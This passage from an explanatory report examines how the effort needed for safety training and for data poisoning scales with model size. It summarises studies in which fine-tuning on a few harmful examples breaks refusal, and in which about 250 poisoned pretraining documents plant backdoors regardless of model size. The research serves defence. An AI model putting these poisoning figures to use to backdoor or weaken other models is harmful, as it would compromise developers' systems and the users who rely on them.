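F(n) = n^0.5 + 0.01·n^1.2

where n is a model's size relative to the smallest one tested. The first type accounts for 99% of the effort at n = 1 and still for 80% at n = 100, so small models mostly reveal the slower-growing cost.

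The effort F is 1.01 at size n = 1 and 12.51 at n = 100. A power law through these points has an exponent of 0.55 and multiplies the effort by 12.4 for each hundredfold increase in size. It predicts an effort of about 155 at n = 10,000. The true value is 100 + 631, or about 731, almost five times as much.

The local exponent also changes with model size, because it is the average of 0.5 and 1.2 weighted by each type's share of the effort. It is 0.64 at n = 100, passes 1 at about n = 2,700 and reaches 1.10 at n = 10,000. A developer who had tested only the small models would expect safety training's share of the budget to keep falling, but it would rise beyond about n = 2,700.

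Canale proves that a power law fitted to small models underestimates the effort larger models need if that effort is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients and different exponents. The fastest-growing terms make up a growing share of the total as models grow, so the local exponent can only rise. Its rate of change with ln n equals the weighted variance of the exponents, which can't be negative. On logarithmic axes the total therefore curves upwards, and a straight line fitted to small models falls below it at larger sizes.

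A fit to small models will instead overestimate the effort needed for larger ones if a failure levels off or disappears as models grow. If effort grew as n^0.5 up to n = 100 and then stayed at 10, the fit would predict 100 at n = 10,000, ten times too much. Undiscovered failures can also bias the exponent, making it too low if they grow faster than the known ones and too high if they grow more slowly.

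The effort needed to train different behaviours may not be additive either, because training on one can improve another. In the Qwen2.5 study, training on truthfulness also lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 points, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. A developer can look for both kinds of bias by calculating the exponent separately between each pair of neighbouring model sizes. If the exponent rises with size, the overall fit is probably too optimistic about larger models, and if it falls, the fit is probably too pessimistic.

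### Fine-tuning that damages refusal

Larger models often need fewer examples to learn safe behaviour, but they may also need fewer to learn harmful behaviour. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied data poisoning, in which harmful examples get into a model's training data. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. They then measured how much each model's harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose.

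Larger models learned more harmful behaviour from poisoned data. For models trained on data meant to make them answer harmful requests, the score rose by 0.063 for each unit of the logarithm of model size (p = 0.001), or about 0.15 for ten times as many parameters if the logarithm is natural. The trend was weaker for political bias (0.040, p = 0.022) and not statistically significant for a backdoor in computer code (0.024, p = 0.13).

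The Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend, as its larger models picked up less of the harmful behaviour from the first two kinds of data. All three trends are significant without Gemma-2, but a developer can't know in advance whether its models will be an exception. The harm score also depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, so part of the trend may reflect larger models' greater ability instead of weaker refusal.

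Later results on fine-tuning are mixed. Like Bowen and colleagues, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoning affected larger models more, in tests on Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. *PoisonForge* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability in 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. All 12 were vulnerable, and ten poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 38.8%.

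Tests of refusal itself show similar damage in models of different sizes. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made refusal collapse in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters had harm scores of 0.20 and 0.22 after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

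Neither comparison rules out an effect of size. If ten examples are more than enough to break both models, the test can't show that one would have broken after three. To measure an effort exponent for the attacker, researchers would need to find the smallest number of examples that damages a model of each size, much as Canale did for corrections.

### Poisoned documents in pretraining

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) came close to such a measurement for pretraining, the initial training of a language model. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens of text per parameter. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish.

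At every model size, 250 documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack had required a fixed share of the text, the number of documents needed would have grown in proportion to model size, with an exponent of 1. Since the number needed was between 100 and 250 for both the smallest and largest models, the exponent must be between about −0.3 and 0.3.

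Souly and colleagues got a similar result for refusal when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A developer therefore can't rely on a larger dataset to weaken the attack.

General damage to a model follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the training text at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law in the corrupted share, but the law's exponent and scale both rose with model size, so a curve fitted to one size would not apply to another. The experiment did not measure refusal.

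Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, and two 2026 follow-ups report conflicting results on how survival depends on model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over another. Before post-training, the effect was about equally strong at all sizes. After the same clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

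Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for a planted harmful action. After clean post-training, the action still appeared at least once in 32 tries on 13% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. The results may differ because of the type of behaviour, the range of model sizes or the post-training data. Until researchers vary these one at a time, a developer can't tell from its small models whether the same post-training will remove more or less of a planted behaviour from a larger one.
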